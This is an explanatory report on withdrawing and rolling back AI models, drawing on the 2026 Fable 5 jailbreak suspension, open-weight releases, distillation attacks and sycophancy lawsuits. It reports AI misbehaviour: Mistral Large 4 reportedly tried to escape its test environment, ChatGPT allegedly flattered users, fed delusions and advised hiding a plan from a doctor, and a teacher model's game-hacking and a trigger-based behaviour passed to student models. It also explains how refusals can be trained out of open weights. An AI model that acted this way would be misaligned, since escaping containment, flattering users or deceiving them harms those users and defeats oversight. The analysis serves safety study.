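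As proposed in June 2026, the scale is still far from a rollback threshold. Anthropic gives no numerical cut-offs and does not explain how to combine the four scores. It promises to start deploying preliminary measures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class, but its example of such a jailbreak is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. A useful trigger would have to come much earlier. Developers would also have to rescore jailbreaks over time, because one that only a specialist knows may later appear on a public forum.

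### Published thresholds

In December 2025, none of the leading developers' safety frameworks set a numerical threshold for how well a released model's safeguards must work, such as a rule that jailbreaks must succeed less than 1% of the time, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored 12 companies' published policies on catastrophic risk against 65 criteria, and no company got more than 10% on the criterion for such a threshold.

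The companies did better at explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, and ten of the 12 scored at least 50% on this. Some frameworks also contained numbers, but not for deciding when to withdraw a model that was behaving badly. OpenAI, for instance, used numbers to define a model capability, describing one level of AI self-improvement as a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic came closer to a rule set in advance. For models that needed its stronger safeguards, it required staff to specify beforehand what evidence would show that the risk was still acceptable, but its framework did not give the figures.

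Newer documents have not filled this gap. Anthropic's jailbreak proposal has no cut-offs, and the monitoring rules OpenAI described in August 2026 set a time limit for dealing with an alert but no failure rate that would trigger a rollback. Developers may well use numerical thresholds internally, especially for ordinary faults such as sycophancy, which catastrophic-risk frameworks would not normally cover. But outsiders cannot tell a developer with a strict private rule from one that decides each case as it arises.

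Developers also have a reason not to publish numbers. Stelling and colleagues note that a California law, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A court could much more easily establish that a company broke a promise to keep successful jailbreaks below 1% than a promise to keep risk "acceptable", so the law may encourage companies to stay vague unless regulators require all of them to publish a figure.

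## How quickly and completely a hosted model can be withdrawn

A rollback threshold is useful only if the developer can withdraw a model that crosses it. This looks easy with a hosted model, because the developer runs the servers and can stop answering requests. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models three days after releasing them. It cut off every user within hours but took almost 19 days to restore the public model.

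### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted organisations. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that people might be able to bypass Fable's safeguards, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, which draws on Politico's reporting. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models.

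Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable down voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the problem was limited and specific. The officials then reportedly gave the company 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Washington time, Anthropic received an order from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed" letter. It told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign national access to either of the two models it covered, even inside the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

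Americans could legally have kept using Fable, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Customers could still use its other models. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order also covered its foreign employees, which could have prevented some of the people best placed to repair the model from using it.

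On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned to users worldwide the next day (Android Authority, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*, 2026).

### The dispute over the danger

Anthropic thought the bypass was too minor to justify a recall. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past them still cannot reach the dangerous abilities. For Fable, Anthropic made this safety margin larger than in any earlier launch, and it says the bypass stayed within the margin. Its best evidence is that the weaker models used for comparison could all write the same demonstration of an attack. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 also found the same software vulnerabilities as Fable.

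Amodei's arguments did not persuade officials, who felt that Amazon's findings were proof enough, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. One official called the order "a last resort" after hours of asking the company to cooperate. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had declined to fix the problem when the government raised it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quotes a senior official who blamed Anthropic's response more than the flaw itself.

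Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials worried about China getting hold of the model, which may have been another reason for the government's action. Anthropic replied that nobody at the White House had raised this with the company and that it blocks access from inside China, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*. It is unclear what evidence the officials had.

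Anthropic's comparison is specific enough to be persuasive about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but less so about what someone might have found next. Officials could reasonably worry that a person who had bypassed the safeguards once would do so again and reach more dangerous abilities. They had little time to find out. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes the order as a blunt instrument, hastily used in place of a scalpel.

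### The price of the repair

To restore access to Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but gives no figure. If it wrongly flagged one request in 100, a programmer whose coding agent makes 500 requests a day would have five of them answered by the weaker Opus 4.8.

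Days after Fable's return, users complained that it restricted coding tasks more than before and refused basic questions about biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Fable had blocked some biology questions from the start, so these complaints may partly reflect an old limit. But the product Anthropic restored was not quite the same as the one it had withdrawn. If Anthropic is right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, the fix restricts customers while preventing very little harm.

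### Servers, resellers and customers' software

Anthropic's older models were already running when it suspended Fable, but a developer that has moved its users to a new version may have kept only a few servers for the old one. Suppose a service needs 1,000 servers and has left the old version on 50. If engineers redirected everyone at once, those 50 would get 20 times the load they can handle, so the engineers have to load the old weights onto the other 950 first. If they do this in batches of 50, and each batch takes an hour to load and check, the rollback takes 19 hours. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 took around 24 hours.

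Hosting a model on other companies' servers adds further delay. Anthropic restored Fable on its own platforms on 1 July, but customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer. A developer can probably switch a model off through resellers faster than it can restore one, since there is less to test, but the developer still depends on their cooperation.

The developer may not know who is using the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers can identify paying customers fairly easily but have more trouble identifying the people who use those customers' products. A developer that wants to block one group of users therefore needs its customers to check identities and share what they find.

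Customers' software can also keep a withdrawn model in use. Companies that build on an API often pin their software to one dated version so that the software's behaviour does not change without warning. If the developer rolls back only the default version, software pinned to the faulty version continues to call it. The developer can disable that version, but the software then stops working unless the customer has arranged an alternative.

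Other customers set their software to adopt the newest model automatically, so they may not realise they depend on it. After the suspension, National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggested that companies check their model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings for anything that still led to Fable or Mythos.

Even if a customer has an alternative model, it may not work. The customer's engineers may have written prompts that suit the new model, or built features that the old one can't support. The longer a version has been in use, the more of this work a rollback undoes. Fable had been out for only three days, so we can learn little from its withdrawal about recalling a model that companies have relied on for a year.

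Developers can settle some of this beforehand by contract. O'Brien and colleagues suggest one clause that permits the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and another that requires customers in safety-critical work to have a backup, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or a human operator. They add that for some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting AI's role from the start may be safer than relying on a backup.

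### Revenue and attachment

Developers also lose money and goodwill when they withdraw a model. A few weeks before the order, Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public at a valuation of more than $900 billion. It refused for about a day to withdraw Fable and gave way only to a legal order. It argued that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models. The case is therefore good evidence that a developer can switch off a model, but not that it will do so voluntarily when it disagrees about the danger.

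When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they felt they had lost a companion, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until 13 February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

GPT-4o was also the more sycophantic of the two models, by OpenAI's own measurements. People probably liked it partly because it flattered them, so the fault made the model harder to withdraw. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, and might have resisted the same protests if the model had been helping people build weapons. But when the problem is sycophancy or emotional dependence, the users who most need protection may object most strongly to losing the model.

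### Fallback versions with faults of their own

Rolling back also depends on the earlier version being safer. In April 2025 OpenAI went back to a version of GPT-4o that was also too flattering. Similarly, if Anthropic is right that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, suspending Fable did little about the specific danger in Amazon's report, because everyone could still use Opus 4.8.

An earlier version may also lack a security fix. Suppose attackers discover a jailbreak in version 1, and the developer trains version 2 to resist it. Version 2 then turns out to give dangerous medical advice. Rolling back removes the bad advice but makes the jailbreak work again, and by now it may be on public forums. The developer has to decide, probably in a hurry, which fault is worse.

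A developer can return to an older model without losing a jailbreak fix if the fix is in a separate classifier, as Anthropic's was with Fable, because the classifier can stay in place while the weights change. But a classifier tuned to one model's answers may miss more when it screens another's, so engineers should test it with the older model. If the fix is in the weights, the developer would have to train the older model to resist the jailbreak too, which would produce a third version with no record of safe use.

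New attacks can make several versions of a model unsafe at once. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers use a leaked model to find ways around another company's filters, and the industry holds emergency meetings about whether to withdraw other models as well. A less capable older model may then be the better fallback, even if its safeguards are worse, because attackers gain less by breaking them.

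### An experiment with a robot arm

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, measured how often rollback works for an embodied agent, an AI system that controls a body such as a robot. They simulated an arm that grasps, aligns and places objects, gave it an upgraded skill, and disturbed it with noisy sensors, delayed movements, unfamiliar conditions or all three. When monitoring showed that the upgraded skill no longer performed acceptably, the system tried to return to the previous version.

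Each of the five randomised runs included 12 rollback attempts for each of the four kinds of disturbance, making 240 attempts in all. A rollback succeeded if it restored a safe, working state. In total, 191 attempts (79.6%) succeeded, and the success rate varied only between 78.3% and 81.7% across the four kinds of disturbance.

The arm's rollback failure rate of one in five does not apply directly to chatbots, because a chatbot's next answer can come from the old weights, whereas an arm may have to recover in the middle of a movement. The disturbances were also in the arm's surroundings or hardware, so the previous version may have faced them too. However, the simulator restored the arm's earlier state instantly. A real arm would have to move back to a safe position, perhaps while holding something, so rollback could fail more often. An agent halfway through changing a company's files is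 somewhere between the chatbot and the arm in how hard it is to roll back.

Qin and colleagues' finding about recovery checks is more useful for chat models. Before activating an upgrade, the system checked whether it could still recover if the upgrade failed. They estimate that only 58.3% of rollbacks would have succeeded without this check, though they calculated the figure from records of the full system rather than by rerunning the experiment. In their example, an upgrade makes the arm grip 40% harder and skip an alignment check. Every movement stays within the safety limits, but the rollback procedure relies on the alignment check, so the upgrade damages the means of reversing it.

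A chatbot update could do the same if it stored users' memories in a format the old version cannot read. A developer can find such problems by rehearsing the rollback before release, with realistic traffic and copies of real customers' settings.

### Fast and slow corrections

The cases so far give a rough idea of how long each kind of correction takes once somebody has decided to make it.

| Correction | Case | Time taken |
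|---|---|---|
| Switch a model off for everyone | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Hours |
| Edit the system prompt | GPT-4o, April 2025 | One night |
| Restore earlier weights | GPT-4o, April 2025 | About 24 hours |
| Repair servers across several companies' platforms | Claude's routing fault, September 2025 | Two weeks |
| Train a new safeguard and get a government to accept it | Fable 5, June 2026 | 18 days |
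| Retire a model that users are attached to | GPT-4o, August 2025 to February 2026 | Six months |

A developer can act within a day if it controls the servers and treats all users alike, but it needs much longer if it has to train something new or wait for other companies. Selective corrections can also be fast, but only if the developer has prepared for them. Blocking a known account is easy, but on the evening of 12 June Anthropic could not distinguish American users from foreign ones. Mythos 5 had far fewer users, all from organisations that Anthropic had vetted, and some of them regained access five days before the public regained access to Fable.

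These times exclude the decision to act, which took longer than the first correction in both of the fastest cases. Officials and Anthropic argued for about 24 hours before the order that ended access to Fable, and OpenAI monitored GPT-4o for two days before editing the system prompt.

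## Released weights, extracted knowledge and distilled copies

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because the model ran only on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. A developer has no such control over weights that others have downloaded or stolen, dangerous answers that they have saved, or models that they have trained on the original model's answers.

### Weights on other people's computers

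If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their framework because the corrections they propose would be "largely unenforceable". The developer cannot block accounts, cap requests or filter answers on machines it does not control.

It can take down the download page, but copying is quick. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral published in October 2026, has a trillion parameters. If each one takes up a byte, a connection of one gigabit per second can copy the whole model in

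8 × 10¹² bits / 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds,

or a little over two hours. Everyone who has a copy can share it, so a developer that removes the original a day later has probably recalled nothing.

The safeguards inside the weights are also open to change. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. On a hosted service, somebody who keeps rephrasing a refused request may attract attention, but nobody is watching a private server. If every attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, 20 attempts would work about half the time:

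1 − 0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.50.

Real refusals are less random than this, because a model may refuse some requests every time. But a user with the weights can also train the model on examples in which it complies, until it stops refusing.

A developer that discovers a fault can publish a corrected version, but if the correction stops the model from helping attackers, they will keep the old one. Unlike an ordinary security patch, such a correction protects people other than the person who installs it. Licences have a similar weakness, since criminals have little reason to respect them. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, anyone who wants to offer the model to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral, a requirement that a cloud company will probably respect.

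Stolen weights are just as hard to recall, and the developer may not know that the theft happened or who has the copy. A thief may keep the weights secret, which limits the number of people who can misuse them but also leaves defenders without a warning. Staged rollout does not protect against theft, since a thief can take the weights of a model that has no users yet. The developer has to prevent the theft, and O'Brien and colleagues advise particular care when partners have access to the weights.

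### Answers that users keep

A hosted model can reveal dangerous information even if its weights stay secure. Someone who uses it to find a flaw in a hospital's software still knows about the flaw after the developer withdraws the model. The same is true of anyone who used Fable 5 to find a flaw before it was suspended.

Repairing the software is the useful correction in this case, as in Project Glasswing. Once the hospital installs the repair, the attacker can do much less with the knowledge. A developer that keeps records of its traffic could search them for flaws that its model revealed and warn the software's maintainers.

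A patch can't protect people from a method for making a weapon as it can from a software flaw. Governments can restrict materials and develop vaccines, but this may take years, and the method can spread in the meantime. One successful request is enough to start that spread, because the user can post the answer online. A developer therefore has to stop the first harmful answer of this kind, and monitoring helps only if it can block the answer before the user sees it.

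### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They write prompts that exercise the abilities they want to copy, collect the teacher's answers, and train the student to predict them. The finished student runs without the teacher, so withdrawing the teacher doesn't affect it.

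A teacher's text contains only part of what the student could learn. Before choosing each word (strictly a token, which may be part of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. A developer with access to these probabilities can train the student to match them by minimising

−Σ p(w) ln q(w),

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for a word and q(w) is the student's. Suppose that the teacher gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 30%. A student that gives each word 50% scores 0.69, while a student that matches the teacher scores 0.61, the lowest possible score. The teacher's written answer would show only "cat" or "dog". Customers of a hosted model usually see just the text, so they need more examples to learn the same thing.

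### The allegations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using distillation to copy Claude's abilities without permission. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the companies reached the model through resellers that ran large networks of fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, one network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests.

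| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Abilities it tried to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive questions to suit censors |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, use of tools |

In total, Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. That averages roughly 700 per account, which a busy programmer's coding agent could reach in a couple of days, so a single account would not look unusual. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns from signs such as repetitive prompts, synchronised timing and shared payment methods.

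Besides collecting finished answers, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to an answer, and had it grade other answers against a set of criteria so that the grades could serve as a reward signal. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. At that speed, a rival could collect a lot of training data from a model even if its developer withdrew it after a few days. Closing the rival's accounts would not recover the data.

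*Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that CNN asked all three companies for comment, but includes no reply from any of them. OpenAI had made similar accusations against DeepSeek and others earlier that month. Others responded by accusing Anthropic of hypocrisy. Financial Express' *'Anthropic has to pay Billions for Theft'* quotes Elon Musk as saying that Anthropic had itself stolen training data on a massive scale. This criticism is about Anthropic's right to complain and doesn't bear on whether the copying happened.

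The dispute reached governments in July, when the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, Kimi K3. China replied that its AI industry had made its progress independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence for the claims about Kimi K3 (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). In September China's commerce ministry called the wider American allegations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

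Anthropic says it traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check this without Anthropic's records, and Anthropic used the case to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. Even if every exchange took place, the totals do not measure how much the student models improved. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges.

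Anthropic also warned that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since a company that collects answers about coding has no need to collect refusals. But a company can train its own model to refuse. In Mistral's comparison of open models, Kimi K3 refused 94% of malicious hacking requests and DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused 51%. Nobody has shown publicly that either model learned from Claude, but if both did, what each company did afterward made a large difference to safety.

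### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Removing every training example in which a model's faults appear may therefore not keep them out of a distilled copy.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They keep only answers made up of numbers and separators. They then train a student on 10,000 of these sequences without mentioning cats, and ask it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" Some students answer "cat" much more often than they did before training.

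Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model. It depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. For example, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Their explanation is that two models with the same starting weights respond to training in similar ways. In a simplified version, the teacher is a copy of the student whose weights have changed by a small amount d, which gave it the trait. Let J be a table of how strongly each weight affects each output on the number prompts, so that the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is proportional to

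d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves slightly towards it, even though the prompts concern only numbers. A student with a different base model has a different J, so the guarantee no longer applies. Even with the same base model, the movement may be too small to produce the trait.

Later tests have given conflicting results on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a fragile artefact. They found it only when they trained a small add-on to the weights, a common method called LoRA that takes less compute, and not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one experiment with a preference for wolves, the student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in 12.9% when the researchers left the prompt out, compared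 with 8.9% for the untrained model.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect after training all the weights of a much smaller model. They also found weak transfer between different models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, the student's preference exceeded that of every control in 97% of runs, and the median increase in those runs was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

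Other experiments with different base models had similar results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a Llama model trained on a million of Qwen's number sequences began naming cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with 57% to 80% for a Qwen student. It also cites work in which preferences transferred between model families more readily through ordinary prose than through numbers.

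Students can pick up faults from a teacher as well as harmless preferences, such as a taste for cats. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment where the only way to win was to hack the game. Students trained on its number sequences tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that did not cheat. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. A developer could easily miss a fault like this, because the student behaves normally unless the prompt contains the trigger.

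These students learned from the teacher's probabilities, which outsiders rarely see. Dubiński and colleagues also passed on the French habit through text alone, but that took 50 times as many number sequences and produced a weaker effect. They found no transfer of a letter-counting skill to a model with a different base. They do not claim that any of this happens in commercial training.

Subliminal learning is therefore a greater concern for a developer that distils its own models than for one whose rivals copy them. A developer distilling its own models has their output probabilities and often uses the same base model for several products. OpenAI, for instance, trains new models partly on example answers written by existing ones. If a developer withdraws a faulty model, it should also identify which other models learned from that model's answers and stop using those answers in training.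 Restoring the previous version does neither. To do both, the developer would need a record of which model produced each part of its training data.

### Publishing weights in steps

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with a 124-million-parameter version in February and publishing larger ones over the next nine months, ending with the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. It looked for problems between releases and could have withheld the more capable versions, but it could not have recalled those already published. A trouble-free period with a small model is also weak evidence about a larger one that can do something new.

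Mistral kept the first step of its Large 4 release reversible by using an API. On 6 October 2026 it offered a preview on its own servers and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions* gave the planned date as 27 October. Between the preview and the release, security companies, vetted partners and public authorities tested the model with lighter moderation and wider hacking abilities. This was a better test than an ordinary API trial, because an attacker who downloads the weights does not have to get past the moderation on Mistral's servers. Cybernews also reports that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment. Mistral said it had expected and prevented this, but anyone who downloads the model has to contain it without Mistral's help.

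The weights Mistral released on 29 October were not those of the preview. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that Mistral had trained the model for three more weeks using customers' feedback, and that its score on a test of coding agents had risen from 28% to 41%. By Mistral's measurements, refusals of malicious hacking requests also rose, from 95% to 97%. Unless the testers repeated their work on the final version, they had assessed a noticeably less capable model than the one Mistral published. According to news.at, Mistral concedes that the model could make real attacks easier and says that it adjusted the safeguards accordingly.

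Developers could avoid this problem by freezing the weights before the final tests. Testers should then try to remove the safeguards by further training, since some users will. The trial still won't cover everything people later do with the model, but the developer can at least base its irreversible decision to release the weights on evidence about those same weights.

Staging also slows distillation, because rivals need the model's answers to train on and can collect far fewer of them when only vetted organisations may use the model.

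### What four months can buy

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If that gap holds, a developer that restricts or withdraws a dangerous model keeps similar abilities from the public for about four months, until someone publishes a comparable open model. Supporters of staged access answer that defenders can use this time to fix vulnerabilities in software.

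Whether four months is enough depends on how fast they work. Suppose that a new model reveals a set of flaws, and that defenders repair 2% of the remaining ones each day. After 120 days,

0.98¹²⁰ ≈ 0.09

of the flaws remain. If they repair only 0.5% a day, 55% remain. Anthropic had already found repair to be a bottleneck, so a developer could help more by paying for repairs than by holding the model back for another month. Waiting also achieves little if the danger is a method that nobody can patch, unless someone uses the time to build other defences.

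The four-month estimate is also for general ability, and the gap in hacking could be longer or shorter. Public tests are a poor guide to that gap because some closed models refuse the tasks. Mistral reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score close to zero for this reason on one test of reproducing and repairing real flaws. Such scores reflect the models' safeguards, so they are little help in estimating what someone could do with the weights.

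### Added risk

Supporters of open release argue that a developer should be responsible only for the risk that its model adds. Suppose existing open models would enable ten serious attacks next year, and publishing a new one would raise the number to twelve. On this view, the developer is responsible only for the two additional attacks, because stopping the release would not prevent the other ten.

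They also say that released weights help defenders. Mistral argues that safety filters on closed models can block legitimate research, and that losing access to a model during an incident can itself become a critical security risk. The suspension of Fable showed how suddenly customers can lose a hosted model. Once a model has been downloaded, nobody can take it away from a hospital's security team or from an attacker.

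The argument that a release adds little risk holds if attackers can already download something equally good for the same dangerous task. It is fairly strong for Large 4. In Mistral's own chart, Large 4 scores 51% on an independent index of finding, reproducing and repairing software flaws, behind two open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (57%) and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%). But the index does not test whole attacks, and a model with a lower average could still be better at some of the steps an attacker needs.

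It is unfair to compare a downloadable model with a closed model of similar ability, because the closed model's developer can block users, read its traffic and withdraw it, so an attacker doesn't have the same access to it. The argument also fails for the first open model to reach a dangerous level, because attackers have no equivalent yet. It can also hide a gradual increase, as a canary comparison can. If ten successive releases each add two attacks, the total rises from 10 to 30, although every developer can truthfully say that its own model added little.

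Estimates of added risk can also be wrong. If a developer learns a month after release that its hosted model is more useful to attackers than it thought, it can restrict the model that day. Once the weights of Large 4 were public, Mistral could only publish a safer version and hope that people switched to it. It therefore needed more confidence in its risk estimate before publishing the weights than before opening the API, even if it expected both releases to add the same risk.

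## Harm to users and actions by AI agents that remain after a rollback

Copies of a model and its saved answers remain after it is withdrawn, and so do other effects of its use. People who trusted it may still believe what it told them or may already have acted on its advice. If it worked as an agent, withdrawing it does not recall messages it sent that people have already read, or restore files it deleted.

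### Lawsuits over long conversations with ChatGPT

On 6 November 2025 lawyers filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the lawsuits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Some of the complaints claim that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch before Google.

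In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), a judge agreed to have 12 such cases handled together. The plaintiffs' lawyers blame the product's design, including a memory that stored intimate details, a humanlike manner, flattery that mirrored the user's emotions, and constant availability that could displace the user's relationships with other people.

OpenAI withdrew its most sycophantic version of GPT-4o at the end of April 2025, but some of the deaths came later. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died on 2 July. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, her mother's complaint alleges that Carrier expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times in 18 months and that OpenAI never intervened. In August, a former technology worker, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed his mother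 and then himself. The estates of both mother and son are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions about her. If these allegations are true, ChatGPT was still dangerous to some people after the rollback.

OpenAI denies responsibility for the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in whose chats ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company's argument that his misuse of the product contributed to his death, if any cause can be identified. His parents had already alleged in their complaint that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations, and that it used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

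The company gave a different answer about Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy who died after a seizure in February 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT planned how she would come off her medication and told her not to mention the plan to her doctor. TRT Haber's *ChatGPT'nin yanlış yönlendirmesi sonucu nöbet geçirerek ölen kadının ebeveynleri OpenAI'a dava açtı* reports that an OpenAI spokesman said she had used a version that is no longer available and that newer ones are better at recognising urgent problems. Even if he is right, withdrawing that version protects only later users.

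The cases are at an early stage, and none of the rulings below decides whether ChatGPT caused a death. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled only that the suit by Soelberg's estate could continue alongside the state case over his mother's death (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In August the judge in the coordinated cases approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight states sued on 14 October and that Florida had sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that a harmful product was safe. Whether the law can hold the company responsible was still an open question on 1 December, according to KQED's *Families Suing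 OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

The number of lawsuits cannot settle that question either. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, so among 500 million users we would expect roughly

500,000,000 × 9/100,000 = 45,000

deaths a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. If it raised the rate by 1%, 450 more people would die each year. OpenAI could not see this in its usage figures, because a user who has died looks the same there as one who has lost interest. A court can instead read what ChatGPT told one person over many months. That may show encouragement, but it is much harder to establish whether the person would have lived without it.

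### Experiments on flattery

Experiments are better at isolating cause, but researchers can ethically test only mild harms. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. It also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with either a sycophantic model or a less flattering one. Those who used the sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated the sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

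*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in politics, based on three experiments with 3,285 participants. Short conversations with a chatbot that agreed with people made their views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. Participants tended to see the agreeable chatbot as unbiased, so they would have had little reason to report it.

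This is good evidence that flattery can change people's judgement after a single conversation. But both studies were short and relied largely on what people said they thought or intended, so they do not show what happens to someone who talks to a flattering chatbot every night for six months, which is what many of the lawsuits are about.

### Harm that builds up below an alarm

Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that their colleagues are plotting against them, or odds of 1 to 19. Each conversation with a chatbot that takes the idea seriously multiplies those odds by 1.05. After one conversation the person's belief has risen to only 5.2%. After 60, the odds have grown by a factor of

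1.05⁶⁰ ≈ 19,

and the person thinks the plot about as likely as not. A classifier that scored the conversations separately would find each of them nearly harmless. The numbers are invented, and real beliefs need not grow so steadily, since friends may disagree or the person may lose interest. The danger is greater for people who have stopped talking to anyone else.

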